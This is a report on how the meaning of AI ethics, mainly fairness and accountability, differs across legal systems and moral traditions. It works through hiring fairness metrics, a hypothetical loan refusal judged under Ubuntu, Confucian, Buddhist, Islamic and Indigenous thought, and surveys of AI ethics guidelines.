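# How the Meaning of AI Ethics Varies Across Cultures and Legal Systems, and How Western Research Shapes It

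## The question and the concepts it needs

AI ethics is the study of how people should build and use artificial intelligence, and what they owe to those it affects. Governments, companies and professional bodies have published many lists of principles for AI, and most include fairness and accountability. Few people object to either word, but laws, moral traditions and publics differ over what the words require. Most of the research that defines them precisely comes from a few Western countries, mainly the United States. This report asks how much the meaning of AI ethics varies and, as a separate question, how far Western research shapes it.

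Hiring software shows the difficulty on a small scale. Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards (2019), in *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?*, examined three products used in Britain, two of them American. One of the American products, Pymetrics, had applicants play computer games, inferred cognitive and emotional traits from their play, and scored them by how closely they resembled people who already did the job well. The company's auditing software checked these scores for bias using the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", under which the lowest-scoring group's pass rate should be at least 80% of the highest-scoring group's. In its published tests, Pymetrics sorted people into eight racial categories, including Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues warned that vendors were exporting American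 ideas of bias along with their products.

Suppose one employer uses such a tool in the United States, France and India. In the United States, the employer can compare pass rates by race and check whether they meet the 80% threshold.

In France, the employer would struggle to make the comparison because French law restricts the collection of racial data. Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) left ethnicity out of the French questionnaire in their four-country survey on fairness for this reason. A good ratio would not prove that the system is lawful either. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) explains that EU law assesses discrimination case by case. A court may find discrimination in a system that passes a statistical test, and it may accept a disadvantage that the test would flag, provided the employer has a legitimate aim and uses proportionate means. In *Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems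 Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law*, Poe (2023) argues that many technical fixes even out results between groups by departing from equal treatment of individuals, which may itself be unlawful. If Poe is right, an adjustment made to satisfy the American check could break the law in France.

In India, the eight categories would put nearly every applicant under "Asian" and miss caste. It is still unclear whether hiring software discriminates by caste. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes the evidence as thin and mixed. One study found that language models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, while another swapped the names in Indian interview transcripts and detected no significant effect. India also has its own long-standing remedy, reservation, which sets aside public posts and university places for disadvantaged castes and other groups. The four-fifths rule doesn't help decide whether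 a company's software should follow the same logic.

### Four ways to measure fairness

Computer scientists have tried to define "fair" precisely with fairness metrics, formulas for testing whether a system treats groups equally in some defined respect. Sasaki and colleagues asked the public about four of them. In the formulas below, S is an applicant's group, Y is 1 if the applicant is qualified and 0 if not, and Ŷ is 1 if the system selects the applicant. N is a number of people, P is a proportion, and the vertical bar means "among those with".

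- **Equal number:** N(Ŷ = 1, S = A) = N(Ŷ = 1, S = B). The system selects as many people from one group as from the other, whatever the size of the groups. (Some papers call this quantitative parity.)
- **Demographic parity:** P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B). It selects the same share of each group.
- **Equal opportunity:** P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = B). It selects the same share of each group's qualified members.
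- **Equalized odds:** equal opportunity, and also P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = B). It selects the same share of each group's unqualified members too.

Suppose an employer has 60 jobs to fill and hires qualified people first. Group A has 200 applicants, of whom 100 are qualified, and group B has 100 applicants, of whom 25 are qualified.

| Metric | Jobs for A | Jobs for B | Share of applicants chosen (A / B) | Share of qualified applicants chosen (A / B) |
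|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal number | 30 | 30 | 15% / 30% | 30% / 100% |
| Demographic parity | 40 | 20 | 20% / 20% | 40% / 80% |
| Equal opportunity and equalized odds | 48 | 12 | 24% / 12% | 48% / 48% |

Under equal number, the employer must hire at least five unqualified people, because group B has only 25 qualified applicants for its 30 places. Demographic parity avoids that, but gives a qualified member of B twice the chance of a qualified member of A. Equal opportunity gives qualified applicants from both groups the same chance, but applicants from B are then half as likely overall to get a job as applicants from A. The four-fifths rule is a looser version of demographic parity, and of these three splits, only 40 and 20 would pass it.

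Equal opportunity and equalized odds coincide here because the employer makes no mistakes, but real tools do. Suppose the employer hired 40% of the qualified people in each group, 40 from A and 10 from B, and gave the last ten jobs to unqualified people from A. Equal opportunity would still hold, but equalized odds would not, because every unqualified person hired came from A.

The only way to satisfy the last three metrics together is a lottery that picks exactly a fifth of every category. It would give A 40 jobs and B 20, and qualified people would have the same chance in both groups, as would unqualified people, but 35 of the 60 jobs would go to people who cannot do them. The lottery would still fail the equal number metric, which conflicts with demographic parity whenever the groups differ in size.

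The arithmetic can reveal these conflicts, but it cannot determine which split is fair. That depends on why half of A is qualified but only a quarter of B, and on whether an employer has any duty to make up for the cause. It also depends on what "qualified" means. In the survey's hiring scenario, it meant high sales after a year in the job. For Pymetrics, it meant resemblance to current top performers, a standard that may reproduce the pattern of earlier hiring decisions. People in different countries also disagree about which metric to use, and French respondents in particular leaned towards the equal-number metric.

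### Accountability as a relation

Accountability, the other word common to the lists of principles, is even looser in ordinary use. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complained that it had become a dustbin for good intentions, and proposed a definition narrow enough to check whether accountability exists in a given case. He defined it as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional body. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need not be legal penalties and may be only public disgrace, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

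The definition excludes much of what is called accountability. Pymetrics released its auditing software as open source, so anyone could inspect the method. This transparency may help a forum judge the company, but it does not oblige the company to answer to anybody. Consulting the public before launch does not qualify either, on Bovens's account, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done. An employer does have to answer for its decision if a rejected applicant can take it to court. According to *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), under the general rules of EU non-discrimination law the employer remains responsible to the victim even when bought-in software discriminates by accident, though the employer may try to sue the developer afterwards.

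Bovens was writing about European government, and other societies may choose a different actor, forum or consequence. The word "accountability" is Anglo-Norman, with roots in the bookkeeping of medieval English kings. French, German and Japanese have no exact equivalent that separates it from "responsibility".

### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about AI ethics and culture tend to mix three claims. The descriptive claim is that people and laws differ on what AI ethics requires. The sociological claim is that research on AI ethics leans towards Western concerns. The normative claim is that non-Western moral frameworks should get more weight.

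The descriptive claim could be true and the sociological one false if people disagreed widely and researchers studied the disagreement in proportion. The normative claim also doesn't follow from the sociological one. A few rich countries produce much of the world's chemistry research too, and nobody concludes from this that chemistry needs a second framework. To argue for change because research is lopsided, one has to show that the imbalance has led researchers to leave something out or get something wrong.

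The most tempting mistake is probably to infer the normative claim directly from the descriptive one. *Is Information Ethics Culture-Relative?* (Brey, 2007) explains the problem. Descriptive relativism holds that cultures have deeply different moral values. Metaethical relativism holds that a moral judgement can be justified in one culture and unjustified in another. Observation can support descriptive relativism, but inferring metaethical relativism from that alone means deriving an "ought" from an "is". Two societies may disagree because one of them is mistaken. The normative claim also does not need relativism. Someone who believes in a single right answer might still want to hear from Confucian or African philosophers, because they may have noticed something others missed.

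### Culture and legal tradition

The descriptive claim depends heavily on the word "culture", which is easy to misuse. Hagerty and Rubinov (2019), in *Global AI Ethics*, define it as a changing repertoire of shared understandings, inseparable from history, politics and economics. People can share these understandings and still disagree, as Americans who argue about immigration share the terms of the argument. The definition is meant to counter what the anthropologist Arthur Kleinman named the trait-list approach, which assigns each nationality its own set of beliefs. Hagerty and Rubinov report that most Japanese families have been rather unwilling to let robots look after elderly relatives, although writers on technology often attribute Japan's supposed ease with robots to Shinto, in which objects too may have spirits.

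A doctor in California could not understand why a Mexican immigrant kept missing clinic appointments for his HIV-positive son, and asked an anthropologist which cultural beliefs stood in the way. The father was a low-paid bus driver who could not afford to miss work. Differences between countries in attitudes to AI may likewise result from income, literacy or broadband speed rather than culture.

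A legal tradition is the inherited way in which a legal system makes, interprets and enforces its rules. The common law of England and its former colonies relies on earlier court decisions, while the civil law of France relies on legal codes. Countries that share a tradition can still have different laws. Britain and the United States share the common law, but Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues point out that British job applicants have general data-protection rights with no across-the-board equivalent in the United States. A country's law can also differ from its culture. Thailand introduced privacy legislation in 1997, but according to research that Brey cites, a decade later the authorities hardly applied it and many Thais were unaware of the notion of privacy.

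### Who does the research, and on whom

Positionality refers to how a researcher's nationality, class, training, employer and other circumstances affect what they study and how they interpret it. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to feminist epistemology and standpoint theory, which hold that what people know depends partly on their social position, and that marginalized people have received less credit for their knowledge than they deserve. The paper contrasts positionality with bias. Calling a system biased means saying that it departs from a standard, which writers often leave unstated. One review cited in the paper found that 82% of 189 papers on bias gave no working definition of it. The paper's example is a website that requires real names. Before anyone can ask whether the site's checks are biased, someone has to take a position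 on what counts as a real name.

Technical work involves many such decisions. *NLPositionality* (2023), a study of language datasets and models, lists some of them: which language to use, which sources to draw on, and whom to hire as annotators. Each can unintentionally make a system work better for some populations than for others.

Some papers now include a positionality statement, in which the authors describe their background and its bearing on the work. In *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023), Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues write that they are men from Indonesia, Cyprus, Iran and Italy, working in Britain as academic and industry researchers. A reader can use this to guess what the authors might have overlooked, but their background does not show that they overlooked it or make their findings false.

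Who researchers study is a separate problem from their positionality. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) introduced the term WEIRD for people from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic societies. In leading psychology journals between 2003 and 2007, 96% of the samples came from Western industrialized countries with 12% of the world's population. The paper reviewed comparative studies to see whether this mattered, and found that WEIRD people were outliers in many domains.

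One of the domains was fairness. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of real money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Players in industrialized countries, mostly students, typically offer 40 to 50% and often refuse offers below about 30%. Some researchers attributed this to an evolved human sense of fairness. Two projects then ran this game and others like it in 23 small-scale societies. In some of the smallest societies, people made low offers and nobody refused them. In almost half of the societies, people grew more willing to refuse as offers became too generous, which undergraduates do not do. When the second player could not refuse, American adults gave on average nearly twice as much as the Hadza of Tanzania or the Tsimane of Bolivia.

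This is good evidence against assuming that American intuitions about fairness are universal, but weaker evidence that culture explains the differences. Henrich and colleagues take no position on where the differences come from, and they expect much of human psychology to be shared. Offers were higher where people traded more in markets and where they belonged to a world religion. Players may also have understood the game differently, and dividing a windfall with a stranger is quite different from judging an algorithm. But AI research has the same sampling problem. Of the papers that Septiandri and colleagues analysed from the main conference on AI fairness, 84% relied on Western participants alone.

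### An older debate

Philosophers debated these questions before AI ethics became a field. Ess (2020), in *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism*, recalls that a visit to Norway convinced him that people there used online communication differently from Americans, and made him suspect that designers were building Western values into the technology. A conference series on culture and technology followed, starting in 1998. At the first meeting, the Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom used Michael Walzer's distinction between "thick" moralities, which are full of local detail, and "thin" ones, which many cultures can share.

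Intercultural information ethics had its name and a symposium in Karlsruhe by 2004. *Intercultural Information Ethics* (Capurro, 2008) defines the field as the study of how information technology affects different cultures and how different traditions understand the issues it raises. A special journal issue on privacy in Asia came out in 2005, and a book edited by Hongladarom and Ess followed in 2007. Brey observed that same year that information ethics was still mainly the work of Western scholars, so this complaint about AI ethics predates current AI systems.

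### What each kind of evidence can show

Brey proposed examining a culture's concepts, codified rules and behaviour to find out whether it holds a value. These need not match. According to one account he cites, traditional Japanese had no word for privacy, yet Japanese people observed conventions that restricted access to information, places and objects. Similarly, the lack of a word for accountability in German or Japanese does not by itself show that the value is absent.

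A law is good evidence of what a state has committed itself to, and court cases show how far the state enforces that commitment, but neither shows whether the public thinks the rule is just. Ethics guidelines are weaker evidence of commitment because an organization can publish principles and ignore them. Surveys can estimate how common a view is if the sample is sound and the question means the same thing in every language. Interviews are better for learning what people mean by their answers, but worse for estimating how many others would agree. Researchers have to observe an AI system in use to learn what it does to people, though what they find in one hospital or police force may not hold in another.

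Counts of authors, institutions and participants are relevant to the sociological claim because they can show that research is concentrated, but they can't show whether the concentration has distorted the results. Of these kinds of evidence, only philosophical argument can directly support the normative claim. It can test whether a conclusion follows and whether a principle holds in hard cases, but a philosopher's reconstruction of a tradition is poor evidence of what people in that tradition now believe.

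## Fairness and accountability in African, Confucian, Buddhist, Islamic and Indigenous thought

In much liberal philosophy, a person is a separate individual who reasons, makes choices and holds rights. Many African, Confucian, Buddhist and Indigenous writers begin instead with relationships and roles, an approach that philosophers call relational ethics. Islamic writers usually begin with duties to God, which include duties to other people. These starting points could lead to different demands on AI or to the same ones. Applying them all to a single decision is one way to find out.

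Suppose a woman who has always repaid her debts asks a bank for a loan to buy a delivery van. The bank's model also uses the repayment records of her relatives and neighbours, many of whom have defaulted. Among borrowers with a record like hers, 6% default, but the rate is 12% among those who also have relatives and neighbours like hers. The bank turns down anyone whose risk is above 10%, so it turns her down. Assume that the percentages are right, so nobody can settle the matter by finding an error in the statistics.

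The obvious liberal objection is that the bank makes her answer for what other people did. Taken strictly, this would rule out all statistical lending, since even the 6% figure comes from strangers who share her history. A liberal has to explain why her past conduct is a fair basis for prediction and her family is not. The usual answer is that she can improve her own record but can't choose her relatives.

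Liberals also disagree with one another. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a bank algorithm that lends less often to an ethnic minority. The gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, but the minority does worse on those measures because of discrimination. Some people would see no bias because the algorithm predicts repayment accurately, while others would still call it biased. The paper opposes imposing the egalitarian view. A liberal who cares most about freedom of contract might also let the van refusal stand, provided the bank explained it and broke no law.

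### Ubuntu

Ubuntu means "humanness" in the Nguni languages of southern Africa, which include Zulu and Xhosa. Its best-known maxim is that a person is a person through other persons. This means more than that people need each other to survive, as the philosopher Thaddeus Metz explains in *Ubuntu as a moral theory and human rights in South Africa* (2011). One can be more or less of a person, he writes, and one becomes more of a person by living in community with others. Speakers may say that someone who fails to live this way "is not a person".

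The computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi used this idea to criticize AI in 2020. According to Wright's *Research summary* (2020), Mhlambi traces how Western thinkers came to treat rationality as the mark of a person. Under Ubuntu, by contrast, personhood is something people maintain by how they treat their community. They can lose it by damaging social progress, social harmony or human dignity, and they can regain it. Mhlambi objects to predictive policing and commercial surveillance because they detach individuals from the community and reduce them to data points. The Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) summarizes his conclusion that the harms of AI, and of automated decisions in particular, are essentially violations of relational personhood.

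Mhlambi's argument is weakest where it moves from what persons are to what a bank may calculate about them. The loan model defines the applicant partly by her family and neighbours, which makes it more relational than an ordinary credit score. The bank could even use Mhlambi's premise to argue that a family's debts are relevant because people are bound up with their families. To answer this, Mhlambi needs a further premise about respect, perhaps that honouring a relationship means taking part in it, and that a bank which watches the applicant's relationships from outside and counts them against her does not honour them. That premise is plausible, but it doesn't follow simply from the fact that people depend on one another.

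Metz comes closer to supplying the missing premise. He divides community into two parts, identity and solidarity. People identify with each other when they think of themselves as "we", feel pride or shame in what the group does, and pursue shared ends. They show solidarity when they help each other out of sympathy. Workers and managers may identify with one another without showing solidarity, while an anonymous donor shows solidarity without identifying with the recipients. Together, the two parts amount to friendship in a broad sense. For Metz, an act is wrong to the extent that it fails to respect friendship or people's capacity for it. A doctor may not kill one patient to give her organs to three others, even if three survivors would have more friendships than one, because respecting friendship doesn't mean producing as much of it as possible.

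On this theory, everyone whose capacity for community passes a threshold has equal dignity, including people who misuse that capacity. Metz bases dignity on capacity because personhood that has to be achieved is a poor basis for fairness. He rejects a traditional view that dignity rises with a person's degree of Ubuntu, so that elders and ancestors have the most.

Under Metz's test, treating a person in a substantially unfriendly way violates her rights unless it is necessary to counter comparable unfriendliness of her own. The applicant has wronged nobody, so her relatives' defaults cannot justify such treatment. But refusing a loan may not be substantially unfriendly. Metz's examples are acts such as slavery, torture and kidnapping, and banks turn away blameless people every day because they have no income. The theory more securely supports a milder verdict, that the bank should have tried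 to find terms on which the applicant could repay.

Metz's *African Reasons Why Artificial Intelligence Should Not Maximize Utility* lists "family first" among the African values that count against building machines to maximize total welfare. Someone who puts family first might use the van's earnings to pay her brother's debts before repaying the bank, and the model may then penalize her for conduct that the ethic praises.

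Ubuntu also suggests a different way of holding the bank to account. In a talk that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarized, Metz described the practice of sitting together until everyone agrees, so that no minority is outvoted, and a preference for reconciliation over imprisonment. The bank would have to meet the applicant, and perhaps her family, and repair the relationship. In an interview that the Berkman Klein Center (2020) publicized, Mhlambi accepted that a search for fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow" and thought this was fine. The delay could still be a problem for an applicant who needs a van this month.

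In *Algorithmic injustice*, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane (2021) combines Ubuntu with Black feminist thought and with a school of cognitive science that treats knowing as something people do together. She proposes four tenets. Researchers should start from the people a system harms most, because they are better placed to recognize the harm. They should stop treating bias as an error they can fix for good by finding the one correct description. They should value understanding above prediction, and they should remember that data science changes the society it describes. Applied to the bank, this means asking why the applicant's neighbours defaulted before asking whether the model passes a fairness metric. If they defaulted because employers shut them out, lending decisions based on those defaults add a second injustice to the first. If nobody in the district can borrow, more people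 there will probably default.

Birhane's first tenet is the easiest to dispute. A rejected applicant knows how the refusal affected her, but she can't see what happened to the other applicants, and a pattern of discrimination may appear only when many results are compared. Birhane acknowledges part of this difficulty when she asks how to reveal harms that neither designers nor communities can see.

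### Confucian roles and harmony

Roger Ames's 2011 book *Confucian Role Ethics* presents a person as the sum of her roles, such as daughter, neighbour or official, with no separate self behind them. Fairness then means meeting the obligations of each relationship, which can require treating people differently. In the *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings, a lord praises a man who testified that his father had stolen a sheep. Confucius replies that where he comes from, upright fathers and sons cover up for each other.

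This premise can change what an AI system produces. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, considers systems, not yet used in any hospital, that would estimate what treatment an incapacitated patient would have wanted. In Western bioethics, a surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, but relatives rarely predict this with more than 68% accuracy. Ahmad suggests that a Confucian system might help the family negotiate instead of predicting a single preference. Adjusting error rates between groups would not make a predictive system help families negotiate.

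Harmony, the other central idea, allows for difference. Confucius said that a noble person harmonizes without conforming, and an early Chinese chronicle compares harmony to a soup, which needs different ingredients. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong has applied these ideas to technology. His 2019 article *Rituals and Machines* draws on the Confucian view that people become good by practising ritual, the shared forms of conduct that run from greetings to funerals, to examine what happens to morality when machines replace people in such dealings. A loan officer who has to refuse someone face to face gets practice in judgement and tact. The assumption that this practice is good is doubtful, because loan officers have also practised prejudice, and many customers may prefer a machine to a clerk who treats them with contempt.

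Confucians could disagree about the van. If the family is the basic unit of moral life, its members may reasonably share credit and debt. Chinese dynasties that honoured Confucius also made groups of households responsible for one another's conduct, under a system called baojia. But Mencius, the most influential early Confucian after Confucius himself, praised King Wen for not punishing the wives and children of criminals along with them. In the same passage, the king attends first to widows, widowers, orphans and the childless. A Confucian could cite this passage to object strongly to guilt by kinship.

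Confucian thought is less helpful on accountability. Ministers and children have a duty to remonstrate with superiors who do wrong, but the superiors may ignore them. Bovens's definition of accountability requires that the actor may face consequences, so remonstrance that a ruler can safely ignore does not meet it.

### Buddhist compassion and karma

Buddhists go further than Ames in rejecting the idea of a separate individual. They hold that there is no permanent self, that everything arises from causes and conditions, and that clinging to a self causes suffering. In his 2020 book *The Ethics of AI and Robotics*, Soraj Hongladarom argues that a machine is good only if it has both technical and ethical excellence, and that ethical excellence includes working to relieve suffering. He calls this ideal "machine enlightenment".

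Peter Hershock's 2021 book *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* focuses on relationships more than on machines. Hershock separates tools, which a person can choose not to use, from technologies, the larger systems of practice that nobody can simply leave. The applicant could go to another bank, but she couldn't so easily leave a society in which lenders watch everyone's connections and where it would be wise to avoid a cousin in debt. This damage to relationships would be a harm even if every prediction were accurate.

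Compassion is harder to turn into a decision. Early Buddhist texts count freedom from debt among the pleasures of a householder's life, and refusing a loan with a 12% chance of default might be kinder. Someone would have to weigh that risk against the suffering of a woman who can't earn a living, and the principle "relieve suffering" doesn't specify how much weight to give each.

Karma, the principle that intentional acts have consequences for those who perform them, can be used both to challenge unfair treatment and to excuse it. In one early discourse, the Buddha teaches that beings are heirs to their own deeds, which implies that the applicant does not inherit her cousin's. The same discourse attributes poverty to a failure to give in an earlier life, and a banker could use this to excuse almost any disadvantage. In another text, however, the Buddha denies that past deeds cause everything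 people feel. Buddhists have also used the tradition to attack inherited status, as the Indian jurist B. R. Ambedkar did against caste.

Karma involves consequences, but it doesn't include a forum where people question the actor and listen to an explanation. Buddhist monasteries created one by having monks confess their faults at a regular recitation of the rules. A bank has no equivalent, and the doctrine of karma gives little guidance to whoever would have to design one.

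### Islamic justice and the public interest

According to Ahmad, Islamic thought starts from divine justice and mercy and regards human life as a trust from God. Muslim jurists have developed a more detailed scheme. The theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, held that the law's purpose is to protect five things: religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Anything that protects them serves *maslaha*, the public interest. In 2022 Amana Raquib and colleagues based an Islamic ethics of AI on these purposes.

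Ezieddin Elmahjub argued in 2023 that Islamic jurisprudence allows two readings of the public interest. Jurists who take it to mean welfare can support building AI wherever it brings large benefits, while those who take it to mean doing one's duty to God can refuse to judge AI by its benefits alone. Jurists have long disagreed about how far public interest may go beyond the texts, so citing the five purposes does not settle whether a particular system is permissible.

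The Quran states several times that no soul bears the burden of another, which seems to condemn refusing the loan because of other people's debts. It also tells creditors to give a debtor in hardship more time, so lenders may be partly at fault for some of the neighbours' defaults. But classical Islamic law accepted some family liability, since a man's male relatives had to help pay the compensation when he killed someone by accident. Most Muslim jurists also forbid interest, so they would consider it wrong to grant an ordinary bank loan at all. In their view, the applicant should seek a permissible arrangement, such as one in which the bank buys the van and resells it to her at an agreed price.

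In Islamic thought, everyone is accountable to God, who questions them at the last judgement, where the consequences are severe. Muslim cities also had a worldly form of accountability in the *muhtasib*, an official who inspected markets and checked weights and measures. A similar official could check a credit model, though the analogy doesn't determine what standard to apply.

### Indigenous duties to land, ancestors and descendants

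The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), edited by Jason Edward Lewis, grew out of workshops in Hawaiʻi and collects guidelines, essays and artworks by people from many communities. Indigenous peoples do not share a single ethics, and the paper does not present one. Under its guidelines, AI systems built with or for an Indigenous community should be accountable to that community first. Some contributors extend this accountability to land, ancestors and descendants. The Lakota artist Suzanne Kite uses the building of a sweat lodge as a model for building a computer, which leads her to ask where the materials come from and what the makers owe to those places.

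If the applicant belongs to such a community, one of the first questions is who allowed the bank to assemble her neighbours' records. Ahmad, citing the CARE principles for Indigenous data, concludes that communities should govern the datasets that come from them. A community might forbid an outside bank to use the records but use them for its own lending fund, in which case the same calculation would be acceptable for the fund but not for the bank.

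Bovens's definition is hard to apply to the wider circle of duties, because ancestors and future descendants cannot question or sue a bank. Someone living has to speak for them, and people may dispute who has the right to do so. A few contributors also ask whether AI itself could become kin. This is more doubtful, since respect for stones and rivers does not obviously extend to a bank's software, and calling the software kin might help the bank disown its decision.

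### Where the verdicts separate

Each view offers some reason to object to the refusal. Metz likewise found, in comparing moral theories, that Ubuntu often supports the same intuition as utilitarian or Kantian ethics but for a different reason. The reasons matter because they lead to different verdicts when the details change.

Suppose the applicant has a poor record, but the model approves her because her relatives and neighbours have excellent ones. A liberal who objected to the refusal because she cannot control her relatives should also object to this approval, since she did nothing to earn the advantage. Someone who follows Metz could be more comfortable with it, provided that her relatives really would help her repay. The Quranic principle forbids making her bear others' burdens, but it doesn't prevent others from volunteering to guarantee her loan, and Islamic law recognizes such guarantees.

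If every relative and neighbour had individually agreed to let the bank use their records, much of the liberal objection about privacy would disappear. The relational objection would remain, because one person's data can reveal things about others, and because a hundred separate agreements may together make a whole district unable to borrow. In the University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), Anye Nyamnjoh argues that writers often invoke Ubuntu without changing the analysis, but that consent and privacy are exceptions because Ubuntu challenges the assumption that individuals can fully exercise data rights on their own. The loan case supports this, since the traditions change the conclusion most on who must agree, and much less on whether to punish one person for another's conduct.

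### Whether these accounts reduce traditions to slogans

Ahmad covers Hindu and Buddhist ethics together in a few sentences about duty, compassion and non-harm. Most Hindu schools affirm a lasting self, which Buddhists deny, so the summary omits the disagreement about personhood that relational ethics is supposed to address. Comparisons like this make it easy to reduce each region's ethics to a single virtue.

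Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, argues in detail against this use of Ubuntu. The word has meant different things in different southern African societies, and "a person is a person through others" became its popular definition only in the early 1990s. Scholars who speak of African ethics often mean sub-Saharan ethics, which excludes about a dozen northern countries. Ubuntu also barely appears in the national AI strategies Yilma examined. *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* adds that treating Ubuntu as Africa's only contribution neglects African thinkers who wrote about movement and encounters with others.

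Yilma cites xenophobic attacks in South Africa as further evidence that Ubuntu has little influence there. This is weaker evidence, because people everywhere violate norms they sincerely accept.

In reply to the historical part of the objection, Metz says he does not claim to describe what any African people believed. Precolonial societies understood Ubuntu in several ways, so anyone who uses the word today has to choose among them, much as South African lawyers still speak of "Roman Dutch law" without reproducing the original. The reply succeeds, but if Metz's theory is a modern construction, it has to rest on its arguments, and its African origins do not make it the view of Africans.

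Some philosophers also think that Metz discards too much. He sets aside the belief that every human being has a spiritual life force, partly because he wants a theory that suits societies of many faiths. Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, objects that Metz himself does metaphysics when he derives moral status from properties that confer value. Metz may therefore be rejecting only African metaphysics, which Flikschuh thinks might deserve the same serious treatment as any other.

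### Relational thought in the West

Western thinkers have also developed relational ethics, so the contrast between a relational South and an individualist West is too simple. In *In a Different Voice* (1982), the American psychologist Carol Gilligan described a morality of care and responsibility, which feminist philosophers developed into care ethics. Kwak and Stefflbauer, in *Analytic Relationality and the Relational Ethics of the Global South*, compare Birhane's work with that of analytic philosophers such as T. M. Scanlon and Stephen Darwall, who explain responsibility through what people in a relationship owe each other. Birhane's own sources include the Russian critic Mikhail Bakhtin and the American sociologist Patricia Hill Collins.

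This overlap shows that Western thought does have relational ethics, but it does not make the other traditions redundant. Metz's theory, for instance, requires identity as well as care, so a bank that generously wrote off the applicant's debts would still fall short if it never treated her as a partner in a shared project. The criticism of AI research can also hold even if the criticism of Western thought fails, because the four fairness metrics set out earlier compare groups by counting their members, and none includes a term for how one person's treatment affects another.

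### Harmony and hierarchy

Suppose the applicant's brothers tell the bank not to lend to her because they do not want her to run a business. A liberal would tell the bank to ignore them, but someone who equates harmony with deference to the family might tell it to listen. Several traditions carry a real risk of subordinating the individual in this way. Confucian ethics has long ranked father above son and husband above wife, and Metz quotes a writer on public policy who takes Ubuntu to put communal interests "over and above the rights of the individual".

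Defenders answer that this objection misreads the ideal. Metz treats community as a standard for judging majority wishes and prevailing customs, so it can't simply mean obeying them. Brothers who coerce their sister subordinate her, which is the opposite of friendship. Confucians can cite the comparison of harmony to a soup, which needs different ingredients, and the duty to remonstrate with superiors who are wrong.

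These are good answers to the philosophical objection, and they bring Metz and the liberal into agreement, but they are less reassuring in practice. A bank that tries to consult "the community" will probably hear first from the people who already speak for it, and a rule that everyone must sit together until they agree puts heavy pressure on a young woman who is the only one to disagree. The procedure needs protection for dissenters, such as a right to appeal privately, and that protection looks much like an individual right.

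### From principle to design

Yilma's other main objection is that Ubuntu is too general to guide a developer. Designers can build a value into technology only if they know what it requires, and he doubts that "a person is a person through others" is specific enough. South African lawyers have had a similar argument for decades. Metz quotes one commentator as saying that the legal meaning of Ubuntu "depends on what a judge had for breakfast". *Once More uBuntu* (Kroeze, 2020) examines an attempt to give the concept definite legal content and finds that the attempt largely failed, partly because some of the proposed rules were social or moral and no court could enforce them.

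Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, try to answer this objection. They call existing treatments of Ubuntu and trust in the AI literature "somewhat superficial" and propose four principles: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity, and "design publicity", which means publishing the reasons for a design along with technical information about it. They then work through the example of a hypothetical tool that advises doctors on antibiotics. Patients, clinicians, pharmacists and developers would jointly define its purpose, decide which data to use, and set the criteria for success. A committee representing all four groups would review the tool after its release.

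Much of this could appear in any guide to participatory design, and Amugongo and colleagues concede that their principles may overlap with others. The idea of design publicity comes from earlier work unrelated to Ubuntu. The treatment of trust and consent is more distinctive. Amugongo and colleagues treat trust as a relationship that developers must maintain for as long as people use the system, so passing an audit at launch is not enough. They also ask for collective consent, in which the community vets a system, in addition to each person's agreement.

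*Beyond the Algorithm* offers another test, in which a hospital could ask whether a clinical tool sustains the relationships on which care depends, as well as whether it is accurate. An accurate recommendation may fail if it ignores a patient's family obligations or capacity to follow the treatment. The hospital could interview patients and check whether they kept to the treatment, but it would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for better relationships.

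Western ethical terms can be vague too. Developers had no instructions for applying "fairness" until computer scientists wrote metrics for it, and they still have to choose among metrics that conflict. Liberal ideas are more precisely specified partly because far more people have worked on turning them into formulas. The bank could easily translate some of the non-Western ideas into rules. For example, it could drop relatives' and neighbours' records from the model unless those people had offered to support the applicant, a rule that Metz, Mencius and many liberals could all accept. Collective consent is harder to specify. The bank would need to know who belongs to the community, who may speak for it, and what happens to a member who disagrees, and the philosophical accounts leave most of that open.

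## What ethics guidelines from different countries say

Governments and companies that publish AI guidelines have to choose specific wording, while philosophers can leave the details open. Researchers have collected hundreds of these guidelines and tagged each passage with the principle it expresses. The same few words appear in nearly all the guidelines. The significance of this agreement depends on what the tags cover and who wrote the texts.

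### Counting principles

*Artificial Intelligence: The Global Landscape of Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) is the best-known count of the principles in AI ethics guidelines. It covers 84 documents found through online lists, Google searches and the references in documents already collected. One researcher tagged the relevant passages, and two then sorted the tags into eleven principles. Five principles appeared in more than half of the documents: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). No principle appeared in all 84.

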